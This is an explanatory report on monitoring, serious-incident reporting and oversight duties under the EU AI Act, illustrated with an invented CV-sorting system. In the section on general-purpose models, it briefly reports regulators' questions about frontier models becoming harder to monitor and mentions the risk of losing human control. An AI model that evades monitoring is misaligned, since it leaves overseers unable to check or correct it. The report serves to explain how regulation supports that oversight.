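# Monitoring and External Auditing of Deployed AI Systems under the EU AI Act

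## What the AI Act requires after deployment, and of whom

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the Union's executive body, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its approach comes from product-safety law. A company must show that certain AI systems meet a list of requirements before selling them in the Union. Afterwards, it must monitor how they perform, report serious incidents and correct problems. The Act also applies to companies outside the Union if they sell these systems there, or if someone there uses what their systems produce.

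### Risk classes, systems and models

The Act's requirements depend on a system's level of risk, and the European Commission's explanatory web page *AI Act* sets out four levels. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and strictly regulates high-risk systems. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties. For instance, a company that offers an image generator has to mark its output as artificial. The Act leaves all other systems largely unregulated, and the European Commission's *European Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* gives spam filters as an example.

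An AI system can be classed as high-risk under Annex I or Annex III of the Act. Annex I lists existing European product laws, such as those on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires assessment by an outside body. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and remote biometric identification. Under certain conditions, a provider can treat a system listed in Annex III as not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, but the provider must document this assessment and register the system.

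The Act also distinguishes systems from models. CV-sorting software is a system that takes in job applications and produces a ranking that a recruiter acts on. The language model it may use, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks competently and that other companies can build into their own products. Providers of such models have separate duties, which do not depend on the two annexes, and providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", have extra duties. One piece of hiring software can therefore involve two sets of rules, one for the firm that made the product and another for the firm that trained the model.

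### Who does what

The firm that makes the CV-sorter and sells it under its own name is the *provider*, and the supermarket chain that uses it to choose applicants is the *deployer*. Under the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, public bodies can also be providers or deployers, and a provider need not charge for the system. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer.

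Each member state has at least one *market surveillance authority*, the regulator that supervises AI systems already on the market. The *AI Office* is the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems that use them. Its powers legally belong to the Commission, because the Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

A *notified body* is an independent organisation, not a regulator, officially designated to carry out *conformity assessments*. These check whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently involve a notified body, so the maker of the CV-sorter assesses its own product.

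Monitoring, auditing and enforcement are done by different parties. The provider monitors continuously, collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use so that it can tell when it must act. Auditing is periodic and is done by an outside party, which may be a notified body, a hired audit firm or an independent model evaluator. The state handles enforcement and can demand documents, inspect premises, order a system off the market and impose fines. None of these substitutes well for the others. A provider that watches its system daily may catch a fall in accuracy that an annual audit would miss, while an outside auditor may report a fault that the provider would rather ignore.

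### The calendar after July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for Annex III systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules would have begun to apply. According to its preamble, the delay was mainly because technical standards and the national authorities were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Harmonised standards matter to companies because anyone who follows one is presumed to comply once the Official Journal has cited it.

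The Commission had wanted to make the start of the high-risk rules conditional on its own finding that standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and Council rejected this and fixed the dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The rules will therefore start on the appointed day even if the remaining standards are still missing, unless the legislators amend the Act again. The main dates, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also sets out, are these:

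| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies; most provisions on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
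| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so the requirements for AI in machines will instead come through the Union's machinery law, also by August 2028.

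Providers of general-purpose models had duties under the Act for a year before the Commission could penalise them. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported in August 2025 that the Commission's power to penalise providers would begin only on 2 August 2026. That date has passed, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the Union and what the companies changed in response.

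### Whether the monitoring duties already apply

The provisions on high-risk systems after release are in Chapter IX of the Act. Article 72 requires providers to run a post-market monitoring system, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. It is hard to say whether these two articles already have any effect.

Under the amended Article 113, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the whole Act applies from 2 August 2026 except where the article sets another date. The later dates for high-risk systems cover only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. In Chapter IX, only Article 78, on confidentiality, has a special date, and it started a year early. Articles 72 and 73, which are also in Chapter IX, have therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

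Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in an online tracker of regulation, lists both duties as in force since that day for providers of AI systems in Annex I products, and describes the Omnibus as having brought them forward. This reading is plausible because the high-risk rules for those products were originally due in August 2027. If the new delay covers only Chapter III, the monitoring duties for those products would apply from the general date, a year earlier.

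Articles 72 and 73 bind providers of *high-risk* systems. The Act's list of definitions does not include that term, so Article 6 determines which systems qualify. However, the legislators postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains Article 6, except for one paragraph on the Commission's guidelines. No system will therefore have the high-risk status that triggers the duty until December 2027. The duty would also lack much of its content now, because the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* shows that providers must gather data to judge whether their systems still comply with Section 2 of Chapter III, which does not yet bind anyone.

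Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems that reached the market before the high-risk rules begin, unless the design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers the whole Act except the bans, including Chapter IX, so it covers a provider that launches a CV-sorter today. A court might treat Article 6 as only a definition and use it to interpret Article 72 before Article 6 formally applies, but the exemption would still keep Article 72 from applying in nearly every case.

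Other parts of the Omnibus fit this reading better than the tracker's. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on the monitoring plan, which is three months before the Annex III date and more than a year after the duty would have begun on the tracker's reading. For machinery, the legislators required new rules mirroring Articles 72 and 73, among others, by August 2028. One reason they gave was that these rules should start together with the Act's own high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) dated the reporting duty to August 2026, but it came out before the Omnibus, when the classification of Annex III systems was due to begin in the same month.

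The more persuasive reading is that Articles 72 and 73 already apply but do not yet bind anyone. They will begin to impose obligations on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The drafting is ambiguous enough that a cautious manufacturer might prefer to have a monitoring system running earlier.

### Systems already on the market

Article 111 will matter long after those dates because its exemption has no general end date. The amended version sets the cut-off at "the date of application of Chapter III" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 111*). Chapter III has several application dates, but law firms such as SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, interpret the cut-off as depending on the class of system, with December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems.

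The exemption applies to a type and model of system. A provider that lawfully puts one unit on the market before the cut-off may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Suppose a firm sells its first CV-sorter in November 2027 and a competitor launches an equivalent product in January 2028. The competitor must monitor its system and report serious incidents, but the first firm need not, even for copies it sells in 2030.

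The meaning of "significant change" is less clear. The preamble to the original Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, equates it in substance with a *substantial modification*. The Act defines that as a change after release that the provider did not foresee in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition does not fit older systems well, because many never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no record of foreseen changes to compare with. The idea of a "unit" also suits a physical device better than an online service that its provider updates every week.

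The exemption in Article 111 ends when a system's design changes, but a system can also get worse while its design stays the same, because the people or data it encounters have changed. Detecting this *drift* is one of the main purposes of monitoring. Article 111 therefore leaves a group of ageing systems outside the Act's monitoring requirements and gives their providers a legal reason not to redesign them. Other law may fill part of the gap, as it does for medical devices.

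Some older systems are exempt only temporarily. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. AI components of certain large-scale EU databases must comply by 31 December 2030.

### Who supervises whom

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities usually supervise AI systems, but the amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of these systems.

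One consists of systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the general-purpose model inside. A chatbot that a model developer runs itself is the plainest case. National authorities nonetheless keep several systems of this kind: those related to Annex I products, those for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The AI Office's other group consists of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or constitute one, under the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online services. There the first check is the risk assessment and audit that the Digital Services Act already requires. (AI systems that the Union's own institutions use fall to the European Data Protection Supervisor.)

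The AI Office can supervise providers, but it can supervise deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. This can split the supervision of a single product. If a model developer sells its own hiring assistant to the supermarket chain, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the supermarket. If an unrelated software firm builds the assistant on the same model, national authorities supervise both the firm and the supermarket, while the Commission still supervises the developer as provider of the model.

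The AI Office and national authorities must coordinate in some cases. Providers of high-risk systems that the Office supervises will report serious incidents to the Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the provider's home state. A national authority that suspects an infringement by a company under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it won't.

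On paper, the Office can enter business premises, order access to an AI system, and appoint independent experts and auditors to help with its supervision. It can also impose fines and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company does not comply. However, the Office can choose whether to appoint auditors, and this power does not oblige any company to undergo regular outside audits.

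The high-risk duties bind no one before December 2027, so no one can yet measure how well they work. Until then, a report must rely on indirect evidence from statistical theory on how quickly a monitor can detect failure, experiments on auditors, studies of AI systems in use, the record of audit laws already in force, case reports of recent incidents, and surveys of the people who would do the work. Each source is relevant to the Act only to the extent that the arrangement it examines resembles one the Act requires, so this section starts with the legal requirements, beginning with what a provider must monitor.

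## The monitoring duties of providers and deployers

The software firm that built the supermarket chain's CV-sorter knows how the tool works but may see very little of what happens after the chain uses it to sort applications. The chain knows whom it interviewed and hired. The Act sets out duties intended to bring this knowledge together, and they will start to apply to tools of this kind in December 2027.

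### Logs and the deployer's part

Monitoring depends first on what the system records. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12*, part of an online guide to the Act, gives three purposes for these logs: helping to identify risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's post-market monitoring, and letting the deployer monitor the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match. Providers of other high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, must decide which events are relevant.

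A typical log would hold the CV, the score, the time and the model version. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that such logs are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A log of scores would not show, for instance, that recruiters never open a CV ranked below twentieth. The argument is conceptual, but it fits Article 12 well, since the deployer is supposed to use the logs for its own monitoring.

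Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have the same duty under Article 26. If the firm runs the CV-sorter as an online service, it probably controls the logs, but if the chain runs the software on its own servers, the firm may have none. Six months is also short for hiring, because both companies may have deleted the record of how the system ranked a recruit before the chain knows whether that person has stayed a year. A suitable period is arguably longer here, though data-protection law limits how long the companies can keep personal data.

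Article 26 of the AI Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. A deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at work, and must tell job applicants if it uses one to help choose among them.

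Many deployers may not realise that monitoring is their job. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a consultant who prepares deployers for the Act describes a common belief that monitoring is the vendor's responsibility. One practitioner's experience with clients cannot establish how common the mistake is, but it is easy to make when most of the Act's text on monitoring addresses providers.

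### What the provider must do with the data

Under Article 72, the provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate its "continuous compliance" with Section 2 of Chapter III. Section 2 covers accuracy, but also risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, transparency and human oversight. A CV-sorter that ranks applicants as well as before could therefore fall out of compliance because a redesigned screen makes it hard for recruiters to question the ranking. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. For example, a CV-sorter may increasingly read CVs written by chatbots.

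The provider then uses what it learns to update its risk management, which Article 9 treats as a continuous process. The *Post-market monitoring guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains that changes in the monitored indicators show when the risk assessment needs revising. If the firm assumed at launch that everyone would apply in Spanish, and a year later a third of applicants write in English, it should reassess the risks even if nobody has complained.

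Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures for complying with the law. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists thirteen aspects the quality management system must cover, including post-market monitoring, the management of modifications, and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The provider can choose how often to test the AI system, including after development, but must commit to a frequency in writing. The Digital Omnibus made more explicit allowance for small and mid-sized companies, but they must still be as rigorous as compliance requires.

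Banks and other financial institutions that deploy AI systems fulfil the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. As providers, they can rely on those rules for most of their quality management, but not for risk management, post-market monitoring or incident reporting. They may build the monitoring of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems into their existing procedures if the level of protection is equivalent.

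### What Article 72 leaves open

Article 72 sets no metric, interval or threshold. It requires only that monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks. This makes sense because no single interval would suit every system, as two examples in AESIA's guide illustrate. In one, an insulin pump's predictions jump from about 45 to 3,640 a minute, and somebody needs to know at once. In the other, a tool recommends staff for promotion, and nobody can tell whether a recommendation was right until the employee has spent some time in the new job.

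The drawback of this flexibility is that a company chooses the measure by which others will judge its product. Two rival firms could even report the same "accuracy" and mean different things by it. AESIA suggests telling managers that "96% accuracy" means that 96 of every 100 employees the system recommended for promotion were correct choices. Statisticians call that figure precision. It doesn't account for deserving employees whom the system passed over, as AESIA acknowledges in its guide, and CV screening systems usually pass over most applicants.

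I think the gap in access to data is more serious, and better metrics would not close it.

Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" or collected from other sources. Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant" and "in accordance with Article 72", so it relies on the same optional wording. A deployer must report risks and serious incidents, but neither article clearly obliges it to send routine figures on whom it interviewed or hired. The firm needs those figures to judge its rankings. It can ask for them in the sales contract, but a large customer can refuse.

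The first version of Article 72, which AESIA's guide reproduces, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of elements to include, by 2 February 2026. The amended text on the AI Act Service Desk replaces this with the guidance due by 2 September 2027, which will include a template. A provider may depart from the guidance if it can show that its plan meets Article 72 another way. Losing the binding template may matter little in practice, because it would more likely have fixed a plan's headings than the thresholds under them. Still, common headings would have made it easier for an authority to compare two firms' plans.

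Certain deployers must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, and update the assessment if relevant elements change. Uuk reports that they will have to use the Commission's template for this assessment once the template is final. The draft template is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

Providers can meanwhile use Spanish guidance for their monitoring plans. AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act* presents 16 non-binding guides developed from a Spanish regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies and authorities try out the rules together. The Commission's working group is to use them as a basis for European guides. The monitoring guide defines an indicator as a piece of data with an acceptable range and a stated consequence if the value leaves that range. Its illustrative ranges include 0–10% for error rate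 and 80–100% for recall (the share of truly suitable cases that the system finds). Many of the other suggested indicators concern processor load, memory or temperature, which can show that a CV-sorter is running but not that it treats applicants fairly.

### What the European standards add

Harmonised standards could fill some of the remaining gaps. The European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC announced the quality-management standard EN 18286 in July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. Since 14 October, providers who follow the standard have been presumed to comply with the parts of Article 17 it covers. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that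 authorities can still ask questions and rebut the presumption, but that the burden of proof shifts in the provider's favour.

The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), describes the monitoring procedures in detail, though the consultation may have led to changes in the final version. It requires monitoring from the day a system reaches the market until nobody uses it. The provider must track whether its measures against risk are working, using feedback from inside and outside the company. This includes feedback from the people the system affects, whom Article 72 does not mention.

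The draft also requires providers to define, as applicable, what counts as a breach of their quality objectives, such as a single event, a number of events within a set period, a gradual shift in performance or a value outside a tolerance range. Providers still choose the numbers, and how much a given threshold can detect depends on the statistics of detection, which a later section covers.

The draft only partly and indirectly solves the problem of access to data. If a provider cannot monitor a system without the deployer's help, it must include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where this is necessary to reduce risk. Article 26 then requires the deployer to monitor on the basis of those instructions. The firm could instruct the supermarket chain to calculate each month what share of men and women it shortlists, and the chain would risk breaching the Act if it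 ignored this. It is less certain that instructions for use can force the chain to hand over the results, so a careful provider would also put that requirement in the contract.

EN 18286 deals with a company's procedures. The standards on the systems themselves are further behind, so a provider could use EN 18286 to organise its checks on bias well before a standard on bias is available. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity were in public consultation in July 2026, with deadlines in July and August. The drafts on bias and data quality had gone to the Commission, with consultations due in September.

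These committees are settling questions that the legislators left open, so it is important that outsiders can follow their work. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked for more openness in how the standards are developed.

### When an update needs a new assessment

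A provider that finds a problem will often want to change the system. If the change is unforeseen and affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, it is a substantial modification and requires a new conformity assessment.

Correcting a spelling mistake on the CV-sorter's results page is clearly not a substantial modification. Selling the same software to choose which existing staff to dismiss would be, unless the original assessment covered that use. Replacing the language model inside the product is harder to classify, because the new model may rank women or older applicants differently, which could affect compliance. Much depends on whether the firm planned for the replacement.

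The draft standard describes how to plan such "pre-determined changes", particularly for systems that continue to learn after release. In its technical documentation, the provider can describe the expected change, the likely effect on performance, the data and tests it will use, and the numerical limits the results must meet. It can also explain how to tell versions apart and assess the cumulative effect of all planned changes, since small updates may add up to a very different product.

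Suppose the firm plans to retrain the CV-sorter every three months and commits to releasing a new version only if accuracy stays within two percentage points of the original and no group's shortlisting rate falls by more than three points. An update within those limits would not be a substantial modification, but the plan would not cover one outside them, so the firm would probably need a new assessment before releasing it.

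This approach rewards providers for thinking ahead, but it gives them a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products, so no outside body normally checks before release whether these descriptions are too broad, though a market surveillance authority could object later.

These rules do not clearly cover drift. The definition in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act covers a change *to an AI system*, so a change in the applicants alone does not seem to count. However, the draft standard requires providers to review the consequences of unintended changes as well as planned ones. If the firm retrains the system in response to drift, the retraining is a change, and the firm has to check whether its original plan covered it.

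### Monitoring general-purpose models

The language model inside the CV-sorter is subject to separate monitoring rules if it is a model with systemic risk. Its provider can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, to show compliance with the Act. In the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to gathering information after a model's release about its capabilities, tendencies and effects. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and log analysis that protects privacy. Signatories that run their own products on a model must monitor it there too. Signatories also make commitments on access for external evaluators, which a later section covers.

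Signatories to the Code must update the risk report they give the AI Office if new information seriously weakens their case that a model's risks are acceptable. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. Article 72 sets no such minimum for high-risk systems. However, the Code is about large-scale dangers, such as help with making weapons or a loss of human control over AI. A model developer could meet all of its commitments without learning whether a supermarket's shortlist is fair. Checking this remains the software firm's job, and the draft quality standard also requires the firm to monitor its suppliers.

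The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, examines who should do this work inside a company. Under Commitment 8 of the Code, a provider must assign four responsibilities:

- *Risk ownership* means managing the risks directly, for example as the head of a research or product team.
- *Risk support and monitoring* means helping the risk owners and keeping track of how they manage the risks.
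- *Risk assurance* means checking whether the company's arrangements are adequate and reporting the findings to those who oversee them.
- *Risk oversight* means supervising the whole process at the top of the company.

The separation is meant to ensure that a manager under pressure to release a model is not the only person judging whether it is safe. Providers must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibilities, and must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission's report interprets these commitments, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. Article 17, which covers high-risk systems, is less demanding. It requires a provider to set out who is responsible for what, but does not expressly stop one manager from both owning a risk and monitoring it.

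Good internal organisation helps only if staff can still observe what a model is doing. Uuk notes that the Commission's recent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also cover reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

### A monitoring plan for a CV-sorter

AESIA's *Guía vigilancia poscomercialización* (2025), the Spanish version of the monitoring guide, works through an invented case about a tool used in employee promotions. An indicator for employees' ethnic group moves away from its historical average, and the system emails the team responsible. The team finds that the tool disadvantages some groups, files an incident report, releases a corrected version and continues monitoring to see whether the correction worked. Monitoring is easier in this case because ethnic group is already among the tool's inputs. The maker of a CV-sorter will often have no such data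 and must rely on its customers.

The plan below is an illustration for the software firm and the supermarket chain. The Act prescribes none of its numbers.

| What the firm collects | From whom | How often | What triggers action | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, language and missing fields of CVs | System logs | Daily, with a weekly review | Weekly average outside the range in pre-release tests | Firm's data team |
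| Shortlisting rates by sex and age group | The chain, as totals without names | Monthly | One group's rate below 85% of another's over three months | Firm's compliance manager |
| Recruiters' verdicts on 200 random CVs, made without seeing the ranking | The chain | Quarterly | Agreement with the system five points below its launch level, or three falls in a row | Firm's data team |
| How often recruiters overrule the ranking | System logs | Monthly | Fewer than 1 in 100 rankings overruled | Chain's head of recruitment |
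| Complaints from applicants and staff | The chain and the firm's contact form | On arrival | One credible complaint of discrimination | Firm's compliance manager |
| Test results for updates, including a new language model | Firm's testers and model supplier | Before each release | Any result outside the planned limits | Firm's head of product |
| Whether recruits are still employed after a year | The chain | Yearly | Higher-ranked recruits no longer stay longer | Firm's data team |

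The sample of 200 CVs adapts AESIA's suggestion to let people decide some cases without the system and compare the results. The sample should include low-ranked CVs, because otherwise the chain learns nothing about good applicants whom the system rejected. But recruiters have biases too, so their agreement with a ranking does not prove that it is right. The rule about three falls in a row also draws on the guide, which describes a system scoring 99.8%, 99.6% and then 99.2%. Every score is above the 98% minimum, so only someone looking at the history would notice the decline. The companies would need to keep some logs well beyond six months for the yearly check on recruits.

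Suppose the chain opens a warehouse in March 2028 and lets people apply by phone. The CVs become much shorter, and the firm notices this in its weekly review. Its data team finds that the system gives short CVs low scores almost regardless of their content. By June, the chain's monthly totals show that applicants over 50 reach the shortlist at 70% of the rate of younger ones, and the compliance manager alerts the chain.

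The chain now has reason to believe that normal use of the system threatens applicants' rights. Article 26 therefore requires it to suspend the system and inform the market surveillance authority. The article does not provide for suspending the system only at the warehouse, so recruiters may have to sort applications by hand everywhere. If this is a serious incident, reporting deadlines also apply.

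The firm retrains the system on more short CVs and runs the tests in its plan. If the plan covers this kind of retraining and the results are within its limits, the firm can release the update without a new conformity assessment. If the only solution is a different model that the plan did not cover, the firm will probably need a new assessment. In both cases, it revises its risk assessment and technical documentation, and checks the monthly totals to see whether the gap closes. If the chain had refused to share those totals, the firm would have known that the CVs were getting shorter and scoring lower, but not that older applicants were losing out.

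## Reporting serious incidents and correcting systems

Once the supermarket chain suspends its CV-sorter because it disadvantages older applicants, the chain and the software firm must decide whether the problem is a *serious incident*. If it is, the firm must report it within days, and a regulator must respond within a week. Otherwise, the firm must still correct a system that breaks the rules, but it has no fixed deadline for reporting.

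### Which harms count

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

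The Act does not define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) offers the most help, giving ordinary events as examples, such as a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy or a period of downtime. These events become serious because of the harm they lead to.

The Commission was due to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025, but it does not appear to have adopted a final version. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page that Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka) wrote after the Digital Omnibus, still lists the guidance as a draft. The bank also expects the reporting duty to start with the high-risk rules, which supports the view that the duty does not bind anyone yet. The Commission's draft has gaps marked for later completion, and its reference to machinery is already out of date.

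The threshold for health is fairly low, since an injury that puts someone in hospital is enough. Damage to property must stop the owner from using it as intended and should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Read literally, this could include damage to inexpensive items such as a kettle, although the Commission also wants companies to consider the scale of the harm and its effect on people's lives. The test for infrastructure is much stricter because the disruption must be irreversible. A two-day power cut that leaves the grid undamaged would probably not meet this test, so it would count only if it also caused another of the listed harms.

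Many providers will have to report only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act. This applies to AI in medical devices, and to Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other Union law. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that these providers report the underlying event to the regulator for their sector, and only the rights aspect under the AI Act. The Commission's draft extends this treatment to all infrastructure systems in Annex III, because energy and water companies already report disruptions under other laws. That seems to go further than Article 73, which refers to the duties of the *provider*. A software company that sells a control system to a water utility may have no such duties of its own.

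The meaning of the rights category therefore matters a great deal, and the European Commission's reading of the Act is most open to challenge here. Unlike the other three categories, this one does not contain the word "serious". The Commission nonetheless wants reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because Article 73 is about serious incidents. This argument is rather circular, since the Act defines a serious incident by listing these four categories. The draft also quotes definitions from the OECD, an international economic organisation, and the Commission hopes to align with them. Under these definitions, an ordinary AI incident can involve any breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, while a *serious* one requires a serious breach. The Act's wording is closer to the OECD's definition of an ordinary incident.

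One of the Commission's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Union law also forbids age discrimination in employment, so the CV-sorter probably qualifies if it has affected enough people to count as "large scale." The draft does not say how many that is, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of other undefined and vague terms in the definition.

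### Showing that the system caused the harm

Under the draft, an incident caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. This holds even when a human decision comes between the two. For example, if an AI tool misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the tool has indirectly harmed the patient.

However, the Commission would exclude harm that results from unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. Article 3(49) contains no such limit, and the exclusion could cause arguments wherever a person is supposed to check the system's output. The tool's maker could say that the doctor should have noticed the mistake. But a provider can hardly call overreliance on automated advice unexpected, because it is a known tendency that Article 14, on human oversight, expressly recognises.

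In hiring, it may be impossible to identify the people harmed. Suppose a system shortlists 20% of younger applicants but only 14% of older ones. Out of 1,000 older applicants, it shortlists 140, compared with 200 at the younger group's rate. If the two groups are equally suitable, about 60 older applicants missed the shortlist because of the system, but no one can tell which 60. A test that requires proof of what would have happened to each applicant therefore can't be met, though the evidence of harm to the group may be strong.

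Article 73 requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, so the firm can report without proving that any particular applicant would have been hired. If someone has died, a suspected causal link is enough.

### When the clock starts

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* shows that the provider must report *immediately* once it has established a causal link or its reasonable likelihood. The numbers of days are outer limits. They run from the moment when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident, so the firm could lose several days if the chain notices a problem and is slow to pass it on.

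The Act is less clear about what a provider must know to be "aware". Taylor Wessing (2025) says the deadlines start once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established at least a likely link to its system. But Article 73 sets the 15-day limit "in any event", which suggests that a provider cannot extend it by taking a long time to establish the cause. The Commission's draft repeats the deadlines without settling this point, so a cautious provider would count from the day it first sees the harm.

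The table compares the deadlines in Article 73 with those in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Event or stage | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
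| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
| Updates | No fixed interval | Every 4 weeks until resolved |
| Final report | No fixed deadline | Within 60 days of resolution |

A *widespread infringement* is a breach of Union law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. One form is an operator engaging in the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. In the Commission's view, a widespread infringement triggers the two-day deadline only if it is also a serious incident. If the chain used the same biased CV-sorter in Spain, Portugal and France, the firm might have two days to report instead of fifteen.

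A provider can meet these deadlines with an incomplete first report and send a complete one later. The draft recommends this when, for example, nobody yet knows whether a disruption is irreversible. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report. This is a weakness compared with the Code, because the first report may contain little about causes.

All these periods depend on when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A provider that examines its data monthly will usually have to report sooner than one that examines it yearly, even if their systems began to fail on the same day. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is meant to prevent providers from benefiting by checking less often, but that article does not set a minimum frequency either.

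### Keeping the evidence intact

The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's examples of such alterations include updating the software of the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and changing log files.

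Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes, but it doesn't need permission. Firms that update an online service every week could still break this rule by accident, because a routine release might erase the version that caused the harm. The simplest precaution is to save the model, its settings and the logs as soon as someone suspects a problem, and then investigate on a copy.

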